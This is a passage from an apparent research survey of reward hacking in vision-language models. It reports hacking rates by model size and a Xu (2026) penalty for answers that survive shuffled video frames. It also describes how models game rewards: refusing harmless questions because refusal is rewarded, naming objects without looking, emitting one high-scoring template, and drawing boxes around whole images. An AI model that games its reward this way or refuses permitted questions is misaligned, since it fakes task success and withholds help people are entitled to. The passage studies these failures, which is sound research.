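|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 40.0 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 35.3 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 41.7 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 26.4 |

Larger models hacked less, and a better reward also helped. Under the outcome-only reward, average quality fell by 0.98 points out of 10 for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model, and 54.9 percent of the 32B model's responses got worse. Under the answer-aware reward, average quality rose slightly at every size, although at least a quarter of the responses got worse. Hacking was more common on ambiguous questions, and the 48.1 percent rate mentioned earlier was measured on those questions.

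The researchers sort the failures into three categories. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless questions because refusing earns a reward. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects or details to satisfy a check without relying on what the image shows. In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the input. They induced reward-form hacking with a reward of $+5$ for one exact refusal phrase and $-1$ for everything else. Under this reward, GRPO had hacking rates of 48 to 53 percent, while RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, had rates of 67 to 68 percent. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2 percent at 2B to 45.5 percent at 8B.

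The hacking rate was higher among examples whose reward had increased, but some of these failures may have existed before training, because the measure doesn't account for whether the supervised model's response was acceptable. The fall in average quality is stronger evidence that the outcome-only reward made the models worse.

Adding visual information to the reward did not always help. The keyword-based evidence check raised the hacking rate at every size, since a model can name an object without looking for it. When the researchers used a VLM judge for the evidence check on questions about charts, the hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They attribute the difference to the more reliable judge. But the tasks also differ, and the judge in training was the same Qwen3-VL-235B that measured true correctness, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge.

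### A penalty for not watching the video

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, followed one such shortcut during training. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a GRPO-style method on questions about videos, using the reward

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. The penalty applies ($h = 1$) when the answer is correct and stays the same after the video's frames have been shuffled. Its strength is $\lambda$.

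The test questions had five options and came from outside the training distribution. Without the penalty, the share of answers that shuffling left unchanged stayed between 75 and 78 percent until about step 16, then rose to 91 percent within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
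|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89 percent before falling. Xu also applied this penalty for 50 steps to models saved at different points in the run without a penalty. The share fell to 60 percent when the penalty started before the sudden rise, but was still 78 to 88 percent when it started after the share had levelled off.

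Xu interprets the lost accuracy as the part that came from guessing, but the penalty could also have caused reward hacking of its own. At $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns $0.9 + 0.1 - 1 = 0$, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model therefore earns more for a wrong answer than for a correct one that doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Many questions have correct answers of this kind, such as the colour of a bus that is visible throughout. Testing questions about order separately from questions about constant features would show how much accuracy the model lost needlessly. The results also come from a single model and a single form of penalty.

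### Failures common to both kinds of training

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking to the gap between true quality and a simpler proxy. They apply this explanation to both DPO and reinforcement learning, but their account of hacking in VLMs covers only reinforcement learning. It describes three patterns, which have different counterparts under direct objectives.

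A model trained with an explicit reward can still learn to answer from language instead of the image. The training runs with the images removed suggest that DPO has the same weakness. The model can also game a specific measure. If it has to locate an object, it may draw a box around the whole image, which is sure to contain the object. Similarly, a model trained on pairs ranked by hallucination rate can lower the rate by naming fewer objects. When a reward checks only the answer, the model can also learn false reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Preference pairs would encourage this too if their labels ignored the reasoning.

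Wang and colleagues also list length and formatting among the features that models exploit, which matches the evidence on surface differences in DPO.

The methods differ mainly in which of the judge's mistakes a model can learn. With a fixed dataset, DPO can teach the model only the mistakes already in the labels, though it may also shift probability to responses that nobody judged. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new responses, so it can find errors in the reward that no existing response would have revealed. In online DPO, the judge also evaluates new responses as the model changes, but the loss still compares only pairs, as in offline DPO. If the text-only judge in OViP tends to overlook invented colours, for example, every new set of pairs gives the model another chance to learn that they are not penalised.

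Updating the judge along with the model can help, but Wang and colleagues warn that without outside information the two may converge on the same errors. OSCAR uses COCO labels as outside information, but these only identify which objects are present. For colours, numbers and positions, OSCAR relies only on the VLM's judgement.
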